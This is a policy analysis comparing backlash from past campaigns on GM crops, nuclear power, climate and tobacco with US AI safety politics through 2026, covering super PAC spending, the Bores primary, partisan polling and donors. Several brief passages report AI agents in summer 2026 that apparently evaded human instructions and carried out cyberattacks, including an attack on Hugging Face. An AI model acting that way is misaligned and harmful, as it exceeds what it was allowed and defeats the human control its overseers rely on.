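In 2016 more than 100 Nobel laureates signed a letter telling Greenpeace to stop campaigning against Golden Rice and other biotech crops, and suggesting that the campaign might be a "crime against humanity". Greenpeace denied that anyone was blocking the rice. It said Golden Rice had failed as a solution and was still not on sale after more than 20 years of research. It also said that companies were promoting the rice to win approval for more profitable crops, and that the proper remedy for malnutrition was a varied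 diet.

Reason's *Over 100,000 Kids Have Died Due to Greenpeace Blocking Genetically Enhanced Rice* (2026) reports an estimate by the researcher Abi Olvera that the delay in introducing the rice killed about 106,000 children in 11 countries and blinded another 210,000 to 425,000. Such estimates assume that families would have eaten the rice and that it would have been ready much earlier without the campaign against it.

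The second assumption is doubtful. An early version of Golden Rice yielded less than ordinary rice in field trials, so its developers switched to another version and did not ask Philippine regulators to assess it until 2017. Campaigners may have slowed the work by encouraging strict and expensive regulation, and activists destroyed at least one test field. But Greenpeace had reason to say in 2016 that there was no finished product for it to block.

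The Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for commercial planting, in July 2021. In October 2022 Greenpeace and Masipag, a network of Filipino farmers and scientists, asked the country's Supreme Court to stop the planting. The court issued a writ of kalikasan, a Philippine remedy against environmental harm, and passed the case to the Court of Appeals. On April 17, 2024, the appeals court revoked the permits for Golden Rice and for an insect-resistant eggplant. It reasoned that scientists disagreed about the risks, so the government had to prove the crops safe first. Greenpeace called the decision a "monumental win", according to TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*. The rice's international developer pointed out that regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had all found it safe to eat.

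PhilRice, the government institute that helped develop the rice, appealed to the Supreme Court. The court was still reviewing the case in December 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Meanwhile, Philippine regulators approved a different GM rice, which has extra iron and zinc, in April 2026. Masipag demanded that the government suspend that rice too.

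### What happened to the campaigners

Critics have blamed campaigners for many deaths, but such accusations don't by themselves show that a movement was harmed. No study seems to have tracked the membership, income or public trust of antinuclear or anti-GM groups through one of these reversals. The indirect evidence shows little sign of a loss.

The German Greens are the easiest to check, because they were the party most committed to the phase-out and they face elections. In February 2025, less than two years after the last reactors closed, the Greens lost about 3 points from the previous federal election. Their coalition partners lost more. The Social Democrats fell about 9 points, and the Free Democrats, who had wanted to keep the reactors available, fell about 7 and dropped out of parliament. The Greens also gained tens of thousands of members after the coalition collapsed in November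 2024. Germans were voting mainly on the economy and immigration, so the result proves little about nuclear power. But if the public had been angry at the Greens over the phase-out, the Greens should have lost more than the Free Democrats did.

In March 2025 a North Dakota jury ordered Greenpeace to pay more than $660 million to the company behind the Dakota Access oil pipeline, over protests in 2016 and 2017. The judge later cut the sum by about half. The case had nothing to do with regret over nuclear power or GM food.

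Evidence on influence is more mixed. Opponents of nuclear power got their condition into New Jersey law, but in a unanimous vote fifty years later, no legislator voted with them. That is a loss of access, but high electricity prices are enough to explain it without any loss of trust. A legislator can respect an environmental group, agree with it about pipelines and still vote for a reactor.

In Europe, campaigners against deregulation lost the 2026 vote badly and also lost some old allies. Greece had helped to lead the halt on GM approvals, but according to Dnews' *Η Σλοβακία δείχνει τον δρόμο για τα μεταλλαγμένα*, its current government is the first there to support such crops openly. The campaigners did win concessions. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* reports that organic farmers may not use any gene-edited plants, that seed bags must carry a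 label, and that plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides can't count as conventional. Slovakia sued after environmental and farming groups made an appeal that, according to GMWatch, 300 organizations supported.

These groups would probably have had less influence in 2026 if they had lost in the 1990s. Winning early gave them a strong bargaining position. Because the 2001 law already covered gene-edited plants, the seed companies needed a majority to change anything, and the negotiations took years.

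The Philippine courts give the clearest evidence against a general loss of credibility. Eight years after more than 100 Nobel laureates condemned Greenpeace, appeals judges accepted its central argument about scientific uncertainty. *The Future of Food and Law II* (ISAAA, 2026) describes a two-day event at which ISAAA, a group that promotes biotech crops, and a pesticide and seed industry association taught Philippine judges about the science of GM crops. The two groups would have had less reason to do this if Greenpeace's arguments no longer persuaded anyone.

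Some scientists and commentators surely trust Greenpeace less than they once did. But several of its harshest critics were hostile from the start. One, writing in Reason, says he has been attacking its position on Golden Rice since 2000. A group can limit the damage by changing its position, as Finland's Green party did when it endorsed nuclear power in 2022.

The record shows that restrictions lost support, but it does not so far show that the organizations behind them lost much. Other people bore most of the harm. In Germany, they were people who breathed pollution from coal plants and customers who paid more for electricity. In the Philippines, they may include children who would have eaten the rice, though nobody can say how many.

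### Years from restriction to reversal

Governments took a long time to loosen most of these restrictions.

| Restriction | Adopted | Loosened | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU halt on approving GM crops | 1998 | 2004, under stricter rules | 6 |
| Germany's first nuclear phase-out | 2000 | 2010, restored in 2011 | 10 |
| EU law on releasing GM organisms | 2001 | 2026, for some gene-edited plants | 25 |
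| West Virginia's limit on new reactors | 1996 | 2022 | 26 |
| Wisconsin's limit | 1983 | 2016 | 33 |
| Kentucky's limit | 1984 | 2017 | 33 |
| Illinois's limit | 1987 | 2023, for small reactors | 36 |
| Montana's limit | 1978 | 2021 | 43 |
| New Jersey's limit | 1973 | 2026 | 53 |

The median restriction in the table lasted 33 years before it was loosened. A typical restriction probably lasts longer, because the table leaves out those that nobody has loosened. More than half of the states that limited new reactors still do, and the EU's rules for crops with genes from other species remain in place.

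The six American limits were between 26 and 53 years old when legislators loosened them, but all six changes came after 2015, within about ten years of each other. Conditions in that decade mattered more than the age of the rules, so these numbers don't mean that a restriction wears out after about three decades. Concern about carbon emissions had made some environmentalists friendlier to nuclear power, and later demand for electricity began to grow quickly again. Without those two developments, New Jersey might have kept its rule for another twenty years.

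The long delay also changes who loses credibility. Most of the people who campaigned for New Jersey's rule in the early 1970s had retired or died by 2026. Anyone who now wants to punish the movement for the rule will have to target younger campaigners, some of whom already support nuclear power.

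## Signs of these harms in AI policy up to late 2026

AI safety advocates have only recently begun to fight over major laws, so it is too early to estimate how quickly the harms from any backlash will fade. But we can check which harms have appeared, who bears them, and whether a policy fight caused them.

Most of the early fights were over state laws. In New York, state assembly member Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most advanced AI models to disclose more about safety. The governor signed it in December 2025. California and Colorado also passed broad AI laws. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI rules from the Republican budget bill. A month later, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate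 with candidates). The network supports light regulation and a national law that would preempt state ones. A rival network, Public First, started some months later to help candidates who favor stricter rules. Its backers include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Leading the Future is therefore the clearest case of countermobilization against AI safety laws, and Public First is countermobilization against Leading the Future.

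Other events make it harder to judge how these fights affected public opinion of AI. In the summer of 2026, leading AI companies disclosed cyberattacks by AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that had apparently evaded human instructions. Many towns were also fighting the construction of data centers. Either could have changed people's minds about AI even if no super PAC had been involved.

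### Party identity

Republicans and Democrats have converged in their concern about AI, whereas they moved apart on climate. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that in June 2025 about 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. Two years earlier, the shares were 59 and 46 percent.

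The share of U.S. adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). It was 52 percent again in June 2026, although concern had kept growing among people under 30. Most of the rise came before the state laws, the super PACs and the summer's incidents.

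Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to distrust the government to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in 2024, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, the shares were 61 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats. The obvious explanation is that Trump had replaced Biden, since people tend to trust a government more when their own party runs it. The timing fits this explanation. Anderson and Bishop also report a similar question from March 2025, before Leading the Future existed and before New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, in which Democrats were already 18 points more likely than Republicans to distrust the United States to regulate AI.

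AI companies have also become more partisan brands. The Washington Times (2026) reports survey results in which OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The difference was 1 point for Anthropic, which the survey first included in 2026. In this case, it is mostly the industry that is losing one party's goodwill.

The best evidence on regulation comes from a question that the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked mostly the same people twice in 2026. In February and March, 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). In June and July, the shares were 80 and 58 percent, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The partisan gap went from 24 points to 22, a change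 that could easily be chance, but Republicans were at least not turning against regulation while the two super PAC networks fought over Bores. The second survey ended on July 19, before most of the companies' disclosures, so it can't show how the incidents affected the gap.

Filling in the later months with other polls could mislead. At the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Shortly before the midterm elections, a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Comparing the two polls could suggest that the summer's incidents had widened the gap between the parties by about 20 points,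 from 5 to about 25.

But two polls can differ that much even when nothing has changed. In July, while Annenberg was finding a gap of 22 points, researchers at Rutgers University began a survey that found a gap of only 5. Their report, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, found that 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans agreed that AI should be strictly regulated because of its risks. Rutgers surveyed volunteers from an online panel, while Annenberg used a random sample. The two questions also measure different opinions. A Republican who wants strict rules may still hesitate to say that the government has done too little, because that criticizes a Republican president.

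The table shows how much the gap depends on the question. It includes a Georgia poll in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) and a national poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| Survey | Answer | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Partisan gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51 | 50 | 1 |
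| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77 | 53 | 24 |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71 | 66 | 5 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80 | 58 | 22 |
| Rutgers, July–August 2026 | AI should be strictly regulated | 62 | 57 | 5 |
| Los Angeles Times, before the 2026 midterms | AI is developing too fast | about 75 | about 50 | about 25 |
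| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 2026 (Georgia) | Government should do more to regulate AI | 82 | 61 | 21 |
| The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | AI is bad for society | 63 | 47 | 16 |

Only the two Annenberg rows can be compared over time, and the others are useful only as single readings. On every question about regulation, most Republicans wanted more. In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten adults, including most people in both parties, said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control.

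There is a partisan gap on AI regulation, but it is less than half the size of the gap on what causes global warming. Nothing so far suggests that a policy fight widened the AI gap, and we don't know whether the summer's incidents did.

Party leaders could still widen the partisan gap. Trump opposes slowing AI down because he fears that China will get ahead, and his voters seem to share that worry. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a September poll in which 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down if it meant falling behind. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead of other countries. A Republican leader could appeal to that priority to oppose safety rules without denying the danger.

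Voters may also begin to see AI as a Democratic issue. In April 2026 they were almost evenly divided over which party would handle it better, with 51 percent choosing Democrats and 46 percent Republicans, according to Fox News (2026). By September, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* was reporting a significant Democratic advantage, though the comparison is again between different pollsters. In the Associated Press poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI.

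### Access and the Bores campaign

In 2026 Bores ran for the House of Representatives in a Manhattan district, and Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to stop him. He lost the Democratic primary in June with about 35 percent of the vote to Micah Lasher's 39 percent. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* compares the spending against him to 2024, when the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio as a warning to other politicians.

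Bores, a sponsor of an AI safety law, lost an election after opponents of the law campaigned against him, much as Mike Castle did after voting for a carbon limit. But we can infer little from the loss about what the opposition achieved, because his rival Lasher had been the favorite from the beginning. The district's retiring representative and the governor both endorsed Lasher, and Michael Bloomberg spent at least $10 million supporting him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. On the prediction market Kalshi, Bores's chance of winning rose from 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race to 31 percent the day before the vote.

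We can't credit the attack with that rise either. It drew press coverage to Bores, but it also led AI safety groups to spend more than $19 million supporting him, much of it near the end. We can't separate these effects in a single race.

The movement lost the seat to Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). In his victory speech, he promised not to take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the race.

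In November two other politicians who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, won House seats with help from Public First (NDTV Profit, 2026). Wiener's win was less surprising, because he was running in heavily Democratic San Francisco. Rutinel's district is closely divided, and he made his work on AI regulation central to his campaign. It was a strong year for Democrats, so that work may not have won him the seat, but it clearly didn't make him unelectable.

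### Why win rates in safe seats prove little

Both networks claimed success. NDTV Profit counted wins for 41 of the 48 congressional candidates (85 percent) backed by Leading the Future, the industry's network, with two races still undecided. It counted wins for 10 of the 17 (59 percent) backed by Public First, which wants stricter rules.

A super PAC can get a high win rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. If it supports 40 candidates with a 98 percent chance each and eight with a 25 percent chance each, it should expect about 41 winners out of 48 even if its money has no effect. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. As of late October, only 5 percent of the direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

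Competitive races are a better test. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) found that most of what crypto and AI super PACs spent on them went to losing candidates. The industry's largest bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on her, and she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

Even these losses are weak evidence of whether the money worked. Most Republicans in close races lost, regardless of which AI network had backed them, because the national swing was against their party.

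Donors also care about what the winners do, and some winners disappointed Leading the Future. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails.

### What the election did to access in Congress

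After the 2010 primaries, Republicans who had been open to carbon limits became afraid to say so. In 2026 politicians seem to have learned the opposite lesson about AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Democrats who campaigned against big technology companies won in several states. Greg Casar, who chairs the House's progressive caucus, said the new Democratic majority should make protecting people from "AI billionaires" a top priority. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser now at a progressive advocacy group, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money. Jacquez has an interest in saying so, but the election results give members some reason to agree with him.

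AI safety advocates can claim little of the credit. Many of the winning Democrats talked about data centers, electricity and jobs, which matter to people who have never thought about AI escaping human control. The summer's cyberattacks probably also helped. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

The result also leaves advocates more dependent on one party. Public First supported candidates from both parties, but several of its Republicans lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks, is one who remains. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman said that no AI regulation can pass the Senate without 60 votes. He was defending his side's position, but he is right about the number,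 so advocates need more access to pass a bill than the industry needs to block one.

Access to the executive branch is harder to judge. Early in 2026, Trump and his defense secretary ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let its technology be used for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The order hurt the company most identified with calls for regulation, but it resulted from a dispute over how the government could use the company's products, not from a campaign for a law. By late September, Anthropic had joined other companies in signing a voluntary accord with Trump on policing themselves, so it had not lost all contact with the White House.

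So far, no one has visibly lost access to Congress because of fights over AI laws, except perhaps Bores. A vote on a binding federal rule would test this much better than an election.

### Donors on both sides

The clearest donor retreat in AI politics is on the industry's side. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave Leading the Future $25 million earlier in 2026 and planned to give the same again. He backed out after heavy pushback from OpenAI employees over the Bores race, according to NDTV Profit. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* dates the decision to September. The lost gift equaled almost half of what the network spent on the midterms. In mid-October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't donate again. Also in October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics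 was clearly not working.

Brockman's decision fits the definition of a backlash cost quite well. Leading the Future attacked a candidate, the attack angered people, and a donor withdrew money the group was expecting. The employees may have had other reasons too, since the incidents came to light the same summer. Conway's exit is less clear, because he started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats and may only have moved his money to a different strategy.

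Nor is the network going away. It had just over $20 million left after the election and plans to spend again in 2028.

Donors who want stricter AI rules gave more after the industry attacked Bores. Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, compared with at least $54 million for Leading the Future. Together, these totals exceed the $79 million that White's spending tracker counts for all AI super PACs in House and Senate races. They may include state races, transfers to other groups, and money that never went through a super PAC.

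Only some of the names behind that money are public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First's super PACs. According to Sledge, Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that the nonprofit not use it for elections. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) notes that the side calling for tougher rules also has a transparency problem.

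The Bores race gives some idea of how concentrated the money is. Transformer breaks down the more than $19 million that outside groups spent in his favor:

| Group | Amount ($ million) | Backers |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | more than 13 | Public First's network, which Anthropic funds indirectly |
| You Can Push Back | 3.3 | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive |
| DREAM NYC | 2.5 | AI workers and people linked to effective altruism and AI safety |

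Public First's network provided about two-thirds of the total. Without it, the other groups would have had to roughly triple their spending to reach the same total. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids depended about as heavily on the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation.

Several of these donors work at AI companies or own shares in them, and would have less to give if those shares lost value. A crash in AI stocks could therefore cut many gifts at once, whether or not the public had turned against AI safety.

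Election spending is only a small part of the field's funding needs. Grants pay for most of its researchers and policy staff, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from one couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The field has already lost one big donor suddenly, for reasons unrelated to any policy fight. The FTX Future Fund, which gave to AI safety among other causes, collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had funded it.

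Election records show no sign of donors retreating from AI safety. They can't show whether grantmakers are giving more or less, so any retreat in the rest of the field remains unmeasured.

### Labels for advocates

Opponents began giving AI safety advocates unflattering names well before the 2026 elections. In a June 2023 essay, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared people who worry about AI risk to a cult. He later became one of Leading the Future's largest donors. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a conference in Paris that "hand-wringing" about safety would not win the AI future. In August 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the "doomer" narratives had been wrong, and that October he accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that suited it.

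The Pulse of NH reported in October 2026 that Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". He used the same word about global warming for years. When a president uses it, he gives his party a strong cue and tells Republicans that the people giving the warnings are dishonest.

There is little sign that the public has accepted it. In the October poll by ABC, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 73 percent of Americans, including majorities in both parties, saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems. Forty percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction. The Republican figure may be lower because of what Trump says, or it may have been lower all along. There is no earlier result for the same question, so the poll can't show which explanation is right.

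To measure the harm from a word like "doomer", researchers would need an experiment like the "carbon tax" one, but varying what they call a proposal's supporters. Without one, they can see that people use such labels but can't measure the effect.

The industry's vocabulary has also acquired bad associations. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won. A politician would hardly have chosen that insult a few years earlier. Opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent between Annenberg's two surveys, and from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans. The second survey ended in mid-July, so the later incidents can't explain most of this change. But people seem to object to the buildings and their electricity use, so renaming them would probably not help for long.

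### Warnings that critics hold against the movement

Credibility can suffer when a warning seems to have been wrong. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to produce false or abusive text in bulk. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People who think AI dangers are exaggerated have cited this ever since. The episode is a weak example of a failed warning, because OpenAI said at the time that it was unsure and was partly testing a cautious way to release models.

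In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The companies didn't pause, and no disaster followed in that time. The letter hadn't predicted one that soon, but a movement can look foolish if it asks for an emergency measure, doesn't get it, and life goes on as before.

Sacks made the argument most directly in his August 2025 post, where he said that "doomers" had expected one leading AI model to improve itself rapidly and leave the others behind, but that competing companies had stayed close together. This was a fair point against people who had predicted a very fast takeover by a single system, but it didn't address concerns about misuse or about companies losing control of their agents.

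A year later those companies were disclosing attacks by agents that seemed to have evaded their instructions, which made one of the movement's main warnings look more reasonable. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, spoke of the risk of human extinction in his victory speech in November. But he raised the risk to attack "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning about their own product, so his speech doesn't show that voters trust the people who give the warnings.

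The polls don't measure loss of credibility either, because their questions are about AI, the government and the companies, not safety advocates. The incidents probably helped the movement's reputation in 2026 more than any policy fight hurt it. Nobody has had time to regret the RAISE Act, which had been law for less than a year when New Yorkers voted in November.

Anthropic's money may hurt advocates' credibility more than old predictions do. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores partly for the support he got from rival super PACs, and Lasher treated the two sides of the race as companies pursuing their own interests. When an AI company pays for a campaign to regulate AI, voters have some reason to wonder whether it wants safety or an advantage over its competitors.

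## Which precedent fits AI safety best

A precedent that is a good guide to one harm can be a poor guide to another, but people who compare AI safety with an older policy fight usually draw all their lessons from one. Someone who expects AI to become as partisan as climate may tell advocates to keep their distance from the left, while someone who has studied the campaigns against GM food may tell them to protest more, and both could be right.

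In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) argues that we should compare AI with technologies that had similar developers and that people had similar reasons to restrain. By that test, AI is closer to nuclear power or GM crops than to electricity, because individual tinkerers developed electricity, whereas a few rich companies build the most advanced AI and governments see themselves as racing each other. Harrison is replying to the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, who argues in *The Coming Wave* that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, always spread in the end, which would make none of these fights relevant. Harrison's estimates of what protest achieved are rough, since he spent only a few hours on most of his cases, but his method of comparing one feature at a time also works for backlash costs.

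### Six features to compare

Party cues affect whether a cause becomes partisan. Trump calls warnings about AI a hoax, and many Democrats campaign against technology companies. But several prominent Republicans, including Senator Josh Hawley and Florida governor Ron DeSantis, are also worried about AI.

Organized opposition to a rule depends on whom it would hurt. Most proposed AI rules would directly cost a few companies and their investors money. A ban on training more powerful models would also deprive users of future products, though they could keep the ones they have.

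A visible accident can stigmatize a technology. AI had several such accidents in the summer of 2026, when companies disclosed cyberattacks by their own agents. No deaths were reported.

Donor retreat does more damage when a movement has few donors, and AI safety has very few.

If a government can easily reverse a restriction, people have less time to regret it, and campaigners lose less credibility. AI rules have been fairly easy to undo so far. Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, as Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes, and the EU has postponed parts of its AI Act. A company that had stopped training models could also restart quickly because it would still have its chips. Nuclear plants, however, often take ten to twenty years to develop, according to AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations*, so repealing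 a ban on them doesn't soon undo its effects.

Finally, people resist a restriction more when they already depend on the product. Hundreds of millions of people use today's AI models, but nobody yet depends on the more powerful systems that safety advocates most want to restrict.

The scores in the table are judgments of how closely each fight matches AI safety in late 2026, from 0 (poor) to 2 (close).

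| Feature | Climate | Nuclear power | GM food | Tobacco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party cues | 2: in the early 2000s leaders were dividing, but some Republicans still wanted limits | 1: German parties split over it, while American parties mostly didn't | 0: American party leaders took no clear sides | 1: both parties were divided, but no president called the warnings a hoax |
| Who pays for the rule | 0: almost everyone who buys energy | 1: utilities, and then their customers | 2: a few seed companies, while shoppers lost little | 1: a few companies, but also smokers, through higher prices |
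| Visible accidents | 1: disasters that nobody can trace to one company | 2: Three Mile Island caused great alarm and no known deaths | 0: only unrelated scares | 0: many deaths, but no single event |
| Concentrated donors | 1: ten foundations gave about half of climate funding | 0: many local groups, with no dominant donor on record | 1: natural-product companies were among the largest donors to American label campaigns | 2: one foundation supplied two-thirds of the main group's budget |
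| Ease of reversal | 2: Congress cut back the 2022 subsidies after three years | 0: most limits lasted decades, and building takes years | 1: the EU's law lasted 25 years, but farmers can plant approved seed within a season | 1: FDA authority has lasted, but companies could quickly return to old practices |
| Entrenchment | 0: fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy | 2: in the 1970s some reactors were running and many more were planned | 1: common in the United States, rare in Europe | 1: tens of millions of users, but an old product in decline |
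| Total | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The totals are too close to show which precedent fits best, and adding up the rows assumes that every feature matters equally. The individual rows are more useful because each relates to a different harm.

### Climate as a warning and a model

Writers who fear a backlash against AI safety often point to climate. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that climate became partisan despite its universal message about saving the planet. Industries threatened by carbon limits spent decades presenting climate as a left-wing issue. The proposed solutions, such as regulation and international agreements, already appealed to the left, and activists made the divide worse by taking positions on many unrelated causes. The essay calls bipartisanship "an unstable equilibrium" and advises AI safety advocates to stay out of every political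 argument they don't need to win. *The current AI strategic landscape*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also warns of a split between left and right.

Polls partly support this fear. The two parties are 22 points apart on whether the government has done too little to regulate AI. In 2001 they were 20 points apart on the cause of global warming, and that gap later tripled. The two questions are too different for the comparison to show that AI will follow the same path, but a gap of about 20 points can be an early stage of a much wider one.

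Other advocates want to copy the climate movement. The writer Erik Hoel, quoted in Transformer, recommended in 2023 that AI safety advocates use "panic, lobbying, and outrage". Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, told Transformer that climate campaigners succeed with very different tactics because they agree on an overall goal. Harrison estimates that protests raised the probability of specific British emissions cuts in 2019 by 40 to 70 percentage points, his highest figure for any case. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a writer who has worked on climate for most of their career, says the movement relied too long on facts and fear, and gained political influence once schoolchildren, investors and elderly Swiss women made climate their own issue.

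These two camps disagree less than they seem to. An advocate can avoid arguments about immigration and still work with parents worried about chatbots, because the parents' concern is about AI. But the climate movement never won Republicans back, so a movement that copies its methods may end up with the same partisan gap. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, draws on his experience in environmental policy but told Transformer that AI safety must avoid the polarization of the climate debate.

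A carbon limit also affects far more people than an AI rule would. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 essay, estimates that cutting emissions means spending many trillions of dollars to rebuild much of the economy, and calls the cost of AI safety measures trivial by comparison. The comparison is plausible for testing and disclosure, but less so for a long pause, which could cost investors a great deal.

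Voters' views on AI also seem less tied to ideology. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and asked them to choose between hypothetical sets of AI rules. People chose rules that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than rules that put innovation first. Those who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly, but being on the left or the right made no difference. This is good evidence that AI is not a left-right issue everywhere. It is weaker evidence about the United States, because the main test of ideology combines all seven countries, and views on climate don't follow the American left-right pattern in most other countries either.

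The forum comment *Climate change issue worked out with polarization involved* objects that the world has made progress on climate despite American polarization, because the problem turned out to be easier to solve without much government help than expected. Safe AI may not become cheap the way solar power did. According to the 2023 essay on climate lessons, safe AI is unlikely ever to have an economic advantage over unsafe AI. If so, AI safety advocates need laws more than climate campaigners did, and a party that refused to vote for any would do them more harm.

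### Nuclear power and GM food

Critics of the opposition to AI prefer different precedents. Reason's *The Coming Techlash Could Kill AI Innovation Before It Helps Anyone* warns that anger over jobs and data centers could do to AI what the antinuclear movement did to reactors and what opponents of genetic engineering did to new crops. It probably overstates what campaigners did to nuclear power, since high construction costs would have stopped many reactors anyway. If AI met the same fate, AI companies and the people who would have benefited from their products would lose out, while the campaigners would get what they wanted. The nuclear precedent is therefore a warning to the industry more than to AI safety advocates.

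Nuclear power is still the best guide to how an accident can affect public opinion. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear energy because opinion on nuclear rules has been very sensitive to perceived risk and to prominent events. Public support for nuclear power plummeted around the world after Fukushima, according to an article in Just Security.

*Notes*, written by a climate worker, argues that a crisis isn't enough, because attention moves on unless somebody keeps up the pressure. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Notes* observes that after the initial shock people began to explain the attack away as a test with the safeguards off. The history of nuclear power fits this view, because an organized movement was ready to use the accident at Three Mile Island.

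A reader replying to *Efficacy of AI Activism* objects that neither nuclear nor GM companies could have spent tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that policymakers didn't see either technology as uniquely important to national competitiveness. Money may matter less than the reader suggests. According to Harrison, Germany's 2010 extension of its reactors' lives was worth about €73 billion in extra profits to energy companies, but the government reversed it a year later. The competitiveness point is stronger. *Live in the Future* adds that nuclear power had no organized supporters beyond the utilities, while companies in almost every industry now use AI and may defend it.

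Harrison makes the best case for GM food as a precedent in a longer study, *Go Mobilize*, based on 70 to 80 hours of research and a survey of six historians. European campaigners beat rich companies without any accident to point to. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 51 to 81 percent in Greece and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep helped change opinion, though neither involved GM crops. The protests were mostly small, yet Harrison estimates that they raised the probability that Europe would halt approvals by 30 to 50 percentage points.

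Some of Harrison's reasons for choosing this precedent have since weakened. In 2023 AI hadn't had an alarming accident either, but now it has. He also believed biotech companies had lobbied harder than AI companies were lobbying. Biotech companies spent over $140 million on lobbying in the United States from 1998 to 2003, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterms alone. Election spending isn't the same as lobbying, but AI safety advocates can no longer assume that they face a weaker industry. But Harrison thought the advocates' main problem was a lack of political allies, and they now have some.

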